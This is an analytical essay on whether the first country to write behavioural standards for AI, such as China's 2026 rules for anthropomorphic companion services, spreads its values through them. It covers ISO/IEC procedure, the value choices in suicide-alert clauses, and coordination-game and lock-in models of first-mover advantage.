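# Whose values are encoded when one country writes the first behavioural standards for AI

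## What a behavioural standard for AI is and how standards are made

A behavioural standard for artificial intelligence is a published document of agreed requirements or guidance on how an AI system or robot should act towards people, including what it may say, when it must stop and whom it must alert. Like other standards, it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. The standards bodies that draft and approve such documents have mostly worked on technical matters, such as the dimensions of shipping containers, and governments largely left that work to industry. Conduct is a newer subject for these bodies, and China is drafting norms for it early, alongside large standards programmes for AI and humanoid robots. Many officials and analysts elsewhere expect the values of whoever writes the first standards to spread with the text.

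### One requirement, several kinds of document

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) contain a clear example of a behavioural requirement. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the measures with four other agencies in April, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover anthropomorphic AI services, meaning AI that simulates a human personality and keeps up an emotional relationship with its users. They do not cover customer-service bots or work assistants.

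Under Article 13, a provider that finds a user is going through extreme emotional swings must promptly produce content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help. If the user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, or is facing or has just suffered a heavy financial loss, the provider must intervene with assistance and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Article 12 requires users to provide those contact details when they register.

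An earlier draft, from December 2025, went further. It required the provider to have a human take over the conversation once a user clearly expressed suicidal intent, according to the law firm William Fry's *China's Draft Framework for Emotionally Interactive AI*. The final text has no such duty. A point in a standard is a value choice when people who agree on the facts could still reasonably disagree about what it should require. Here, people who agree on every fact about suicide risk could reasonably prefer either version, or a third in which the system offers a crisis line and tells nobody.

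Article 13 is law, not a standard. The nearest voluntary counterpart comes from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes standards. Its standard on AI companions, IEEE 7014.1, contains 29 recommendations on topics such as deception, flattery, dependency and crisis situations, according to Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*. In *Intimate Functionality*, the working group's chair, McStay (2026), lists "steering distressed users toward human help" among the standard's remedies. This is roughly what the first half of Article 13 requires, but it includes neither the phone call to the family nor a penalty. McStay concedes that such a standard "counts for little" until regulators refer to it.

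Most standards are of other types, such as interface standards, which fix how things connect. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) describes how crews from other cities came to help fight the great Baltimore fire but stood idle because their hoses did not fit the local hydrants. With hose couplings, it matters far more that everyone uses the same design than which design they use. Conduct is mostly different, because two companion apps can treat a suicidal user in quite different ways and both still work.

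Performance and product-safety standards set a result that a product must achieve, such as a gas stove heating up without its parts expanding and causing a leak. A limit on how often a chatbot may miss signs of suicide risk would be a performance requirement, while a rule about what it does after noticing them would be a behavioural one. A document can contain both kinds of requirement, so the labels apply to individual clauses more than to whole documents.

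A technical regulation is a product rule that the law makes compulsory, often by referring to a standard. The term comes from trade law on goods, so it fits a chatbot service only loosely, but Article 13 is also compulsory. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 200,000 yuan, about US$30,000, where a violation harms someone's life or health. A law can also call for standards to be written, as the Chinese measures do in this field, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). Those standards would presumably have to settle what the law leaves open, such as what counts as a clear sign of suicidal intent.

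Companies write behavioural norms too. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution for its Claude models, and each company can change its document without outside approval. Zhao and Xu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, likewise distinguish the design guidelines of Microsoft, Google and Apple from the standards of ISO, IEC, IEEE and national bodies. This distinction is procedural and a poor guide to influence. McStay and a colleague surveyed 1,009 British teenagers who use AI companions, and 78 per cent reported using ChatGPT in that way. For most of those teenagers, the norms that matter today are probably OpenAI's. A norm that prevails because products that embody it are widely used, without any formal approval, is a de facto standard.

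### From proposal to publication

Büthe and Mattli describe four ways that product standards are made. A government agency with sole authority can write one. Several agencies can compete, and one may win because it controls the market that producers most want to enter. Companies can compete in the same way, as they did over Blu-ray discs. Or the interested parties can negotiate a text in a recognised organisation. This last route is the usual one in most industries, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) dominate it internationally. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (United States Studies Centre, 2024) puts their combined share of international product standards at about 85 per cent as of 2010.

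The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, one for each country. On any given committee a country may be a participating member, with a duty to vote, or an observer, with a right to comment. Since 5 October 2026 both organisations have worked from a single rulebook, which ISO (2026) announced in a letter to its members that May. The rulebook itself, the Directives of ISO/IEC (2026), takes a text through these stages:

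| Stage | Text | What happens | What the text needs to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Participating members vote, normally over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of votes in favour, and four or five members who commit experts |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus, as the chair judges it |
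| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies may vote, over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies may vote, over six weeks | The same two thresholds |
| Publication | International Standard | The central office corrects errors and publishes | |

A draft that passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes skips the approval stage. After publication, the committee decides from time to time whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the standard.

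A draft can win two-thirds of the participating members' votes and still fail, because no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be negative. Suppose 30 participating members vote and nobody else does. If 20 vote in favour and ten against, the draft meets the first threshold but fails the second, since a third of the votes are negative. It would need 23 votes in favour to pass. If ten countries from outside the committee also vote yes, the ten negative votes are exactly a quarter of the 40 cast, and the draft passes. Each country has one vote whatever its size, so the country that proposed a text cannot pass it alone, and it may need the support of countries that took no part in the drafting.

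A national body that votes against a draft standard must give technical reasons, and its vote is not counted if it gives none. If it is unclear whether its comments are technical, the committee's officers consult the national body and, if they cannot agree, refer the question to the management board. This rule is sensible for standards on screw threads, but it could matter a good deal for behavioural standards. A country that objects to a clause on alerting a user's family, because it thinks differently about privacy, would have to present a moral disagreement as a technical one.

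Much of the influence over a standard's text comes before any vote. ISO/IEC ask whoever proposes a new standard to make every effort to supply a first working draft and to nominate a project leader. A national body holds the committee's secretariat, which prepares and circulates drafts, handles comments, sets meeting agendas and nominates the chair. The chair leads meetings and has no vote, but decides when the members have reached consensus. Consensus means the absence of sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity, and the rules state that sustained opposition is not a veto. A convenor leads each working group, and a project editor may look after the wording.

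The rules require all of these people to set their national positions aside. The experts in a working group act in a personal capacity, even though a country appointed them. It is hard to tell from outside how far people manage this. Büthe and Mattli also note that consumer groups and other non-commercial interests tend to be under-represented in standards bodies generally.

Other bodies distribute votes differently. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are states. Companies can join its technical work and contribute text, but only states decide on standards with policy or regulatory implications. In 3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile networks, the voting members are mostly companies, each with one vote. A country with many member companies can therefore have many friendly votes, which is impossible in ISO. Both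 organisations call the person who steers a piece of work the rapporteur. In 3GPP, the rapporteur also edits the draft.

A national regulator that wants to be first can move much faster than any international committee. ISO and IEC now cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. IEEE 7014.1 took nearly two years, from project approval in March 2024 to board approval in February 2026 (IEEE, 2026). The Chinese agencies went from a public draft to a final, binding text in about four months.

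### The first-mover argument

People on several sides believe that standards spread values. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, cites multiple accounts that accuse the Chinese state of using ISO and IEC to project authoritarian values. It also quotes the American and Australian governments, each of which wants international standards to reflect its own values. A government that fears China's influence for this reason, and hopes to have the same influence itself, accepts that standards can spread values.

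The argument that the country that writes first sets the values others live under rests on four premises: the text cannot avoid value choices (content), the first text shapes later ones (priority), other countries adopt it (spread), and it is hard to change afterwards (persistence). The strong conclusion needs all four, so someone who gave each premise a 70 per cent chance and treated them as independent should give the whole argument only about 24 per cent. The premises are probably not independent, since a text that many countries have adopted is also harder to change, but the calculation is a useful check because the argument can seem more likely than it is.

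Evidence for the content premise would be clauses that drafters with the same facts wrote differently for reasons of principle. Xin Yanyan (2026) draws such a contrast in *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("value embedding and procedural defence"). On Xin's reading, the New York and California laws on AI companions treat the AI as a neutral tool, leave the relationship to the user's choice and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese draft starts from the user's vulnerability and asks designers to build values in. Evidence against the premise would be independent drafters repeatedly arriving at the same wording, or clauses that evidence about outcomes could settle alone. A behavioural standard may well contain many clauses of the latter kind, but the premise requires only that some important clauses could not be settled that way.

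One could test whether writing first matters by following a first draft's wording through comments and ballots to see whether anything survives that the other countries would not have written themselves. Evidence that committees routinely rewrite first drafts, or that later writers start afresh, would count against the idea that it does. As a small example, the human-takeover clause in the Chinese draft did not survive into China's own final measures. Tallies of who holds which chair or secretariat are weaker evidence, because they show an opportunity to influence a text but not whether anyone used it. The United States Studies Centre compiled such tallies over two decades and found a steep rise in Chinese leadership posts, but concluded that any "capture" of ISO and IEC had yet to become apparent.

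A behavioural standard can spread in several ways. National bodies can adopt an ISO or IEC standard as their own. Regulators can cite it, and the World Trade Organization's TBT Agreement pushes them towards international standards when they write technical regulations. A manufacturer may also build to one country's rules and sell the same product everywhere. Adoptions, citations and exported products that keep the original behaviour would all be evidence for the premise. Similar rules alone would not be, since two countries worried about the same suicides may write them independently. Evidence against the premise would include countries writing their own rules, or companies switching a behaviour off when they sell abroad. China's measures apply to services offered to the public inside China, and Latham & Watkins think it unlikely that they reach providers based offshore, so if the measures'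 values do spread, it will probably be by some route other than legal force.

Persistence depends on lock-in, which occurs when users would lose more than they would gain by changing a standard. American offices still print on letter-size paper while most of the world uses A4, though few people would defend the difference on its merits. Evidence of lock-in in behavioural standards would be clauses that users openly dislike but keep because of the cost of switching. Frequent revision would be evidence against it, as would companies changing how a chatbot responds to distress through an ordinary software update, without having to change anything else in the system. A clause's age proves little either way, because a clause can also last for decades when everyone is content with it.

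## How value choices enter a technical standard

The first-mover argument begins with the content premise, that a behavioural standard cannot avoid value choices. A clause contains a value choice if two societies that agreed on the facts, including whom the clause would help and what its drawbacks would be, could still want different text. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) quotes a similar test for software from Kraemer and colleagues, who consider an algorithm value-laden if people with different value judgements could have a rational reason to design it differently. For example, a designer can tune a medical test to miss fewer infected patients or to send fewer healthy ones to surgery, and medical knowledge alone cannot determine which is better.

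Suppose one country wants companion apps to phone a suicidal user's family because it believes such calls save lives, and another opposes the calls because it believes they drive users away. This is a factual dispute, and good research could end it. If the research showed that the calls save a few lives but expose a great many private troubles, and each country kept its original view, the remaining disagreement would be about values. Most real disputes probably involve both facts and values.

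### Where the choices sit

Value choices are easy to miss in definitions. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), the guide for committees that write safety clauses, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. This leaves out privacy and dignity. A committee that applied the definition strictly to a companion robot would count a user's overdose as harm, but not the robot telling the user's employer about it, unless the disclosure also made the user ill. The definition works well enough for the guide's own examples, such as helmets and floor coverings.

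Even defining "adult" can involve a value choice. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name a contact whom the company may alert if the user seems to be in danger of self-harm. The contact must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea. OpenAI is presumably following local rules, but no fact about human development justifies a higher age in South Korea than in Japan.

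Omissions are harder to spot because there is no text to object to. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that the European Commission's original proposal for an AI Act did not cover chilling effects, in which people withdraw from a service because they are unsure what happens to their data. With distress alerts, the chilling effect would be that users stop telling the app anything. A standard could require providers to count every alert they send and still miss this effect, because providers cannot log conversations that did not happen. Leaving the effect out of the standard favours alerting, whether or not the drafters intended that.

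A default determines what happens to people who never change their settings. OpenAI has chosen opposite defaults for adults and for teenagers who have linked their account to a parent's. Its alert system includes adults only if they name a contact and that person accepts. For the teenagers, OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says the company alerts parents to signs of acute distress unless the parents have opted out. The company expects some false alarms but thinks it "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. The difference may rest partly on facts about teenagers, but it must also rest partly on a view of how much privacy a 16-year-old should have. China's measures on anthropomorphic AI services instead require every user to supply a contact at registration.

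Standards often come with tests, and somebody has to decide which answers count as correct. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an updated model behaved as desired in 91 per cent of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. An automated grader marked the responses against OpenAI's own written guides to good responses. With a different guide, the same model would get a different score. When psychiatrists and psychologists rated responses, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Some of that disagreement probably reflects ordinary uncertainty about what helps patients. Still, a standard that required 90 per cent on such a test would look like a pure performance requirement, but would in effect require systems to behave as the guide's writers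 thought best.

Orwat and colleagues similarly point out that each fairness metric rests on its own idea of fairness. A regulator that chooses one metric therefore also chooses a theory of justice, and the numerical result makes that choice look more neutral than it was.

When drafters write an open clause, such as an instruction to "respect social morality", they leave the choice of values to someone else. A real example is a Chinese standard on generative AI that lists violating "core socialist values" first among its content risks (Zhu, 2024, *China's Approach to AI Standardisation*). European texts have vague terms too. Orwat and colleagues found five quite different things that "the common good" might mean for AI, including harm to whole groups of people and the loss of jobs. Legislators can often leave a term vague because a judge will later interpret it with a particular case in view.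 A chatbot provider has to interpret it before release and for all its users at once. The values that reach users are therefore those of whoever interprets the clause, which may be a regulator, a testing laboratory or the provider's lawyers.

Risk thresholds are the clearest example of value choices in a technical standard. ISO/IEC's safety guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Any clause that requires a product to be safe therefore depends on somebody's values, but the guide does not specify whose values to use when a standard applies in many societies. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) identifies three trade-offs in setting thresholds: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to count the cost of reducing a risk, and what to do when all of these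 are uncertain.

Philosophers of science call the general problem inductive risk. *Inductive Risk* quotes Richard Rudner's 1953 argument that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so how strong the evidence must be before a scientist accepts the hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. Heather Douglas, quoted in *Gatekeeping* (2026), contrasts emergency rooms, where doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. An AI system that watches for signs of suicide could reasonably follow either model.

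### A worked example

Suppose a draft standard requires companion apps to run a distress detector and alert a relative whenever it flags a user. The figures here are invented. An app has 1,000,000 users, of whom 5,000 (0.5 per cent) are at risk. The detector correctly flags 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 995,000. The app therefore sends 4,500 correct alerts and 49,750 false ones, so only about one alert in 12 concerns somebody at risk.

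Let *B* be the average good that a correct alert does and *H* the average harm that a false one does. The 500 people whom the detector misses drop out of the comparison, because they get no alert either way. Alerting does more good than harm if

4,500 × *B* > 49,750 × *H*, which means *B* / *H* > 49,750 / 4,500 ≈ 11.

So the clause is worth having only if a correct alert does about 11 times as much good as a false one does harm.

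Medical statisticians use the same calculation. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, call the ratio an exchange rate, meaning the number of false positives that are worth one true positive. In their example, a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. They regard this number as a preference, which can differ between a young father and an older man who dislikes invasive procedures. Given the same test results, a society that applied a rate of 9 to distress alerts would reject the draft clause, and one that applied a rate of 20 would accept it.

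Better engineering can help a good deal. If the detector still caught 90 per cent of people at risk but wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the rest, the required ratio would fall from 11 to about 2, and many societies that had disagreed about the clause could all accept it. More often, though, an engineer can reduce false alerts only by missing more people. Suppose the same detector also has a strict setting, which catches 60 per cent of those at risk and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

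| | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict setting | 3,000 | 9,950 | 3.3 |
| Original setting | 4,500 | 49,750 | 11.1 |
| Extra alerts from the original setting | 1,500 | 39,800 | 26.5 |

As the last row shows, the original setting produces more than 26 extra false alerts for each extra correct one, compared with the strict setting. A society that thinks a correct alert does 20 times as much good as a false one does harm should therefore prefer the strict setting, though it would accept the original if the alternative were no alerts at all. A society that puts the ratio at 30 should prefer the original setting, and one that puts it at 2 should want no alerts. The three societies would write different clauses about the same detector, even though all of them understood how it works.

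If anything, the invented numbers make the detector look too reliable. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, the detector would send about 37 false alerts for each correct one. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies and found that the algorithms caught 45 to 82 per cent of cases and wrongly flagged 5 to 9 per cent of everyone else. They judged this too inaccurate for screening. The comparison is loose because most of those algorithms predicted later events from health records, which is a different and probably harder task than noticing what a user has just typed.

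Human review would also improve the figures, and trained staff at OpenAI check each case before the company sends an alert. If reviewers in the example removed nine in ten false alerts and kept every correct one, the required ratio would drop to about 1.1. But strangers would read the private conversations of 54,250 people, nearly 50,000 of whom were never at risk. Some societies would mind that more than others, so the review clause also encodes a value choice.

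Research could establish how often a correct alert leads to help and how often a false one leads to a family quarrel or a beating, but not how many exposed secrets are as bad as one death. Some people would refuse to weigh these harms against each other at all. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) notes that many would object to a "utilitarianism of rights", which treats violations of rights as harms to be added up with the rest. Someone with that view might require the user's consent before any alert, whatever the ratio. That position is also reasonable, and it produces a fourth clause.

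### The neutrality objection

Many engineers would say that this misdescribes what standards committees do. Loya and Boli gave the scholarly version of the engineers' view in 1999, as Bjørkholt recounts in *The Politics of International Standardization* (2025). They saw standardisation as the work of technicians who share a body of universal scientific knowledge, and they denied that rivalry between states shapes the results. ISO's description of a standard as "a formula describing the best way to do something" likewise assumes that there is a best way to find.

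For some clauses they are right. Bjørkholt gives the example of credit cards, which have the same dimensions everywhere so that they fit any cash machine. Hardly anyone minds which size it is, as with the fire hoses in Baltimore, and game theorists would call this a simple coordination problem. The shape of a robot's charging connector is the same kind of problem, and so is the format of the message that carries an alert from an app to a phone.

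Other clauses divide people over money. When ISO standardised shipping containers, it approved lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet. None matched the 24- and 35-foot boxes of the companies that had started the business, so those companies faced large conversion costs. Bjørkholt uses this conflict to argue that standardisation is political, but the conflict fails the test for a value choice. The companies wanted different text because of what they had already built, and compensation could in principle have satisfied them. Compensation would make little sense for a country that objects to a clause because it thinks the clause betrays its citizens' confidences.

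The objection fails for clauses like the one in the worked example. Experts can measure how often a detector errs, but their expertise does not settle how to weigh one kind of error against another. A small addition can also turn a neutral clause into a value-laden one. An alert format that only sets the order of the date and the phone number is neutral, but requiring a field for the user's own words is a value choice. OpenAI made the opposite choice when it kept chat details out of its notifications. Bjørkholt also reports that ISO's standards on societal matters, such as social responsibility, have been more contested than its technical ones. Behavioural standards seem likely to be similarly contested.

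A more modest version of the objection is that committees should stick to measurement. They would specify how to test a detector and report its error rates, and legislators would decide when a provider must alert someone. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) takes roughly this position for Europe, arguing that the law, not a standard, should settle which infringements of fundamental rights are acceptable. This division of labour is sensible and would keep many value choices out of standards. But a standard that left out when to alert, and whom, would specify little behaviour. Legislators would also still have to make the choice or, if they wrote an open clause, hand it back to whoever had to interpret that clause.

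### Whose values, if the values are common?

A clause may also express values that are not particular to the country that wrote it. China's measures, the IEEE standard on AI companions and OpenAI's training all steer distressed users towards human help, and it would be strange to call this a Chinese or an American value. If no society would reasonably want the opposite, the clause has moral content but involves no value choice in the sense used here, and it gives the first writer no special influence. Most clauses in a good behavioural standard may well be like this.

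People agree less as the text gets more specific. They agree on encouraging people to seek help, but not on whether to alert a relative as well. Consensus among experts is also weaker evidence of common values than it may seem. OpenAI consulted clinicians from a network whose members have practised in 60 countries, which gave it a wider range of views than most national committees can draw on. But clinicians share a professional training that teaches particular views about confidentiality and when to break it, and the panel did not include users' relatives.

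## When writing first gives an advantage

A standard gives its writer influence abroad only if other countries have a reason to follow it, however many value choices it contains. The priority premise holds that they do, because the first text shapes the later ones. Economists and political scientists have worked out fairly precisely when this should happen. It depends on how much countries gain from using the same standard, how much they dislike each other's standards, and what the first country was first to do.

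### Four ways to be first

A country can be first to publish a standard at home, propose one to an international body, sell products that behave in a particular way, or make a rule compulsory. A different country can be first in each case. Companion apps were on sale years before anyone wrote rules for them. China published a draft before IEEE approved its voluntary standard, but IEEE gave that approval before China had a final text. New York and California already had laws in force when the Chinese measures took effect.

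Publishing a standard at home takes little effort and commits the country to little. Other governments get a text to copy and some idea of what the country will want in negotiations, but the country can still change its mind, as the Chinese agencies did about human takeover.

Proposing a standard abroad gives a more definite advantage, because the proposer usually supplies the first working draft. Büthe and Mattli add that ISO and IEC committees decide a standard's scope and basic principles early and its details later, and reopen settled decisions only if a draft fails outright. A country that joined late might still change the wording of an app's alert to a relative, but probably not the principle that the app sends one.

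Selling products first leaves users with habits and companies with equipment suited to a design, which can make it a de facto standard before any committee meets. Making a rule compulsory is the strongest commitment, since companies that want to sell in the country must comply. But even control over a market may not last. Büthe and Mattli describe a Japanese ski standard of 1986 that denied a safety seal to every foreign manufacturer, ostensibly because Japanese snow was different. It lasted about one ski season before American and European trade complaints ended it.

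### Coordination with a conflict inside it

In 1991 the political scientist Stephen Krasner described international standards as a coordination problem in which countries disagree about the solution. As Büthe and Mattli summarise the argument, a common standard may leave every country better off, but the more powerful countries often get most of the benefit. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive coordination game, or by its older name the "battle of the sexes", after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different outings. Henry Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle*, recalls that the political scientist Jack Knight used such games to argue that power matters more to how social rules emerge than most economists think.

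Suppose that countries A and B each have a preferred norm. Each country gains *c* if both use the same norm, and a country that uses the other's norm loses *v*, which measures how much it minds living under values it does not share. The table gives A's payoff and then B's, with invented numbers in the last two columns:

| Outcome | In general | *c* = 5, *v* = 2 | *c* = 1, *v* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
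| Both use A's norm | *c*, *c* − *v* | 5, 3 | 1, −3 |
| Both use B's norm | *c* − *v*, *c* | 3, 5 | −3, 1 |
| Each uses its own | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Each uses the other's | −*v*, −*v* | −2, −2 | −4, −4 |

Suppose *c* = 5 and *v* = 2. If A commits to its own norm, B gets 3 by following and 0 by refusing, so B follows. A gets 5 and has no reason to change either. The outcome (5, 3) is therefore stable, meaning that neither country can do better by changing its norm alone. (3, 5) is stable for the same reason. A gets 5 if it commits first and 3 if B does, so committing first is worth 2.

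With *c* = 1 and *v* = 4, B would get −3 by following A's norm and 0 by refusing, so B keeps its own norm whatever A does. A also keeps its own norm whatever B does. A therefore gains nothing by committing to its norm, however early or firmly it does so.

Following makes sense only if *c* is larger than *v*. When it is, committing first is worth *v*, the difference between the leader's *c* and the follower's *c* − *v*. With Baltimore's fire hoses, *v* was close to zero, ignoring the cost of replacing old equipment, so committing first would have brought little advantage. Committing first is worth most when countries dislike each other's norms a good deal but need a common one even more.

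The country that follows may still do better than if neither had led. Suppose neither country can commit and each has to guess what the other will do. The game then has a third equilibrium, in which each country uses its own norm with a probability of 70 per cent. A country gets an average of 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 from using its own norm and 5 × 0.7 − 2 = 1.5 from using the other's, so it has no reason to prefer either. A follower gets 3, which is twice as much.

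All this assumes that the first country has really committed itself. If A has only published a text, B can publish another and wait. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) describes how standards committees can turn into wars of attrition, in which each side hopes the other will give up first and the delay uses up much of what both stood to gain. In the simplest version of such a war, with *c* = 5 and *v* = 2, waiting reduces the two countries' combined payoff by 2 on average. Each has an expected payoff of 3, the same as if it had given in at once.

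Power can also matter more than timing. Suppose A has such a large home market that it gains only 1 from a common norm, while B gains 5, and *v* is 2 for both. A would get −1 by following B, so it never does. B's best choice is then to adopt A's norm, even if B published its own years earlier. Farrell and Klemperer discuss a similar possibility, reverse lock-in, in which the early mover has to adapt to a later one that refuses to change, but they expect it to be rarer than ordinary lock-in.

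### Network effects and lock-in

The gain *c* often comes from network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, distinguishes direct effects from indirect ones. A telephone becomes more useful directly when there are more people to call, while a popular computer becomes more useful indirectly because it attracts more software. For companion apps, an indirect effect might be that crisis services learn to handle one kind of alert. Farrell and Klemperer call network effects strong if they outweigh each user's own preference between the options, which in the game means that *c* exceeds *v*.

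Early choices have more influence when many countries choose in turn, an effect the economist Brian Arthur modelled in 1989. In a simple example, 100 countries choose one after another between two norms, A's and B's. Each country gets a benefit of 2.5 from using the norm it prefers, plus 1 for every country already using the norm it chooses. The first three countries prefer A's norm and choose it. The fourth prefers B's, but it chooses A's because it would get 3 from A's and only 2.5 from B's. The gap grows with each choice, so every later country also chooses A's norm, even if all 97 countries after the first three prefer B's.

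The countries in Arthur's model are short-sighted because they count only those that have already chosen. A patient country might pick B's norm in the hope that others would join it. But Farrell and Klemperer point out that patience can make an early lead even harder to overcome. If everyone expects others to choose as earlier countries did, a small early lead is enough to convince them that the minority norm will never grow. They use the name "New Hampshire Theorem" for the related result that earlier adopters' preferences get more weight, after the American state whose early primary gives its voters unusual influence over presidential nominations.

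Switching costs then keep the early choice in place. They include any investment a user would have to repeat after switching, such as the time it takes to learn new software. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David presented as an inferior design that survived because typists had already learned it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute the details of that history. They also doubt that network effects matter much in general, which Klemperer regards as probably a minority view.

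Lock-in can also stop countries from adopting an international standard. Household plugs differ even among countries with the same voltage, and some countries' designs are less safe than they could be. Büthe and Mattli note that a common plug would require hundreds of millions of adapters and eventually new sockets in every wall. In *Rational Incompatibility with International Product Standards*, Barrett and Yang (1999) modelled a country whose consumers already own an older domestic technology. They found that, except in unusual circumstances, neither the country's companies nor a government concerned for its citizens' welfare had an incentive to adopt the international standard. They cite a 1989 count in which only 17 of roughly 89,000 standards recognised in the United States had international origins. That count predates the TBT Agreement, and by 2010 Büthe and Mattli reported that most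 new product standards were essentially international. Still, when a country writes the first international standard, other countries may already have domestic standards they would rather keep.

### What a late writer gains

A country that waits can learn from the first country's mistakes. Suppose a clause on alerting relatives is equally likely to do 4 units of good or 4 units of harm, and a few years of use somewhere would show which. The expected gain is zero for a country that adopts the clause now and cannot change it later, but 2 for a country that waits and adopts it only if it works, minus whatever its citizens lose through the delay. Economists call this the option value of waiting.

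If the first country could easily drop a bad clause, it would lose only the years of the trial and have much less reason to wait. Lock-in therefore increases both the power and the risk of writing early. Farrell and Klemperer also note that competition for the early mover's advantage can make adoption inefficiently fast. If governments all believe the first-mover argument, they might write behavioural standards before anyone knows what works.

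High-definition television shows the risks of going first. Japan developed the first standard, an analogue system called Hi-Vision, which the American film industry initially supported. Hart (2009), in *Technology Standards*, recounts how the United States chose a digital approach in 1993, Europe dropped its own analogue system soon afterwards, and Japan kept Hi-Vision for too long before also going digital. The three ended up with incompatible digital standards. Japan's early start won it no lasting followers, and its attachment to its own design delayed its move to a better one. The outcome also suggests that *c* was fairly low, since televisions in one country do not have to receive broadcasts from another.

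### Who gets into the committee early

Publishing a standard first at home may have little to do with being early in international standard-setting. Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, start from the same coordination game but ask why companies from some countries become first movers and others second movers. They attribute the difference to how well a country's own standards system fits the international one. They call the effect "largely accidental", because national systems took shape long before anyone expected them to matter abroad.

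The United States has several hundred organisations that write product standards. They compete for members and share news of international projects only with those members. A European country typically has one national body, organised much like ISO, which passes news to companies and combines their views into a single national position. This gives European countries an advantage in ISO and IEC, because a company that hears of a project late misses the stages that matter most, and a country whose delegates disagree in public cannot easily claim that a change would satisfy it.

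To test this, the two authors surveyed standards managers and technical experts in 2001 and 2002. They received 1,385 responses from companies in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain, in five industries that ranged from steel to medical devices. Büthe and Mattli report these differences:

| | American companies | European companies |
|---|---|---|
| Expect standards to be made increasingly at the international level | 87% | 95% |
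| Think standards should be made first and foremost at that level | 52% | 93% |
| Usually hear of a new international standard at the preliminary stage | under 7% | over 11% |
| Know of it by the public enquiry stage | under 70% | 83% |
| Consider (early) involvement important to their influence | 73% | 79% |

National power does not easily explain the gap in the second row, since the United States and Europe were about equally strong and companies rarely asked their governments to intervene. European companies said the first proposals for new standards were closer to their existing practice, as one would expect if they had helped write them. A European company was also almost 7 percentage points more likely to be "often" involved than an otherwise identical American one.

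*New Global Rulers* (2011), a later book by the same authors, adds a comparison with accounting standards. The American system is better coordinated in that field, and American interests tend to prevail, according to their summary in The Regulatory Review, *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*. This is probably the best evidence for their theory, because the advantage shifts between the same two powers when the fit changes.

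The survey is limited as evidence about AI because it is a quarter of a century old, included no Chinese companies and no software industry, and recorded what companies said about their influence without tracing particular clauses. Some of the differences it found are also modest. But it weakens the idea that a government can gain priority simply by issuing a national standard first. On Mattli and Büthe's account, a country with a slower government and a well-organised national body could publish nothing at home and still have more influence on the ISO text. According to a catalogue summary of *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts*, a chapter of the 2011 book, the advantage is narrower still, because ISO and IEC procedures reward involvement that is both early and uncontested. Uncontested involvement may be hard to achieve now that so many governments are interested in AI.

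### Phones and manners

A telephone call between Lagos and Lima fails unless the networks at both ends follow compatible rules, so *c* is very large. Care robots in different countries don't need to share the same manners. A robot in Osaka can wait to be invited into a patient's bedroom while one in Oslo knocks and walks in. The side of the road people drive on is a closer comparison. Everyone within a country must follow the same rule, but Britain and France have managed with different ones, and carmakers sell both versions.

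So for much of AI behaviour, the game may be closer to the one with *c* = 1 and *v* = 4, in which each country keeps its own norm. Where countries already agree, as they do on encouraging distressed users to seek help, *v* is zero.

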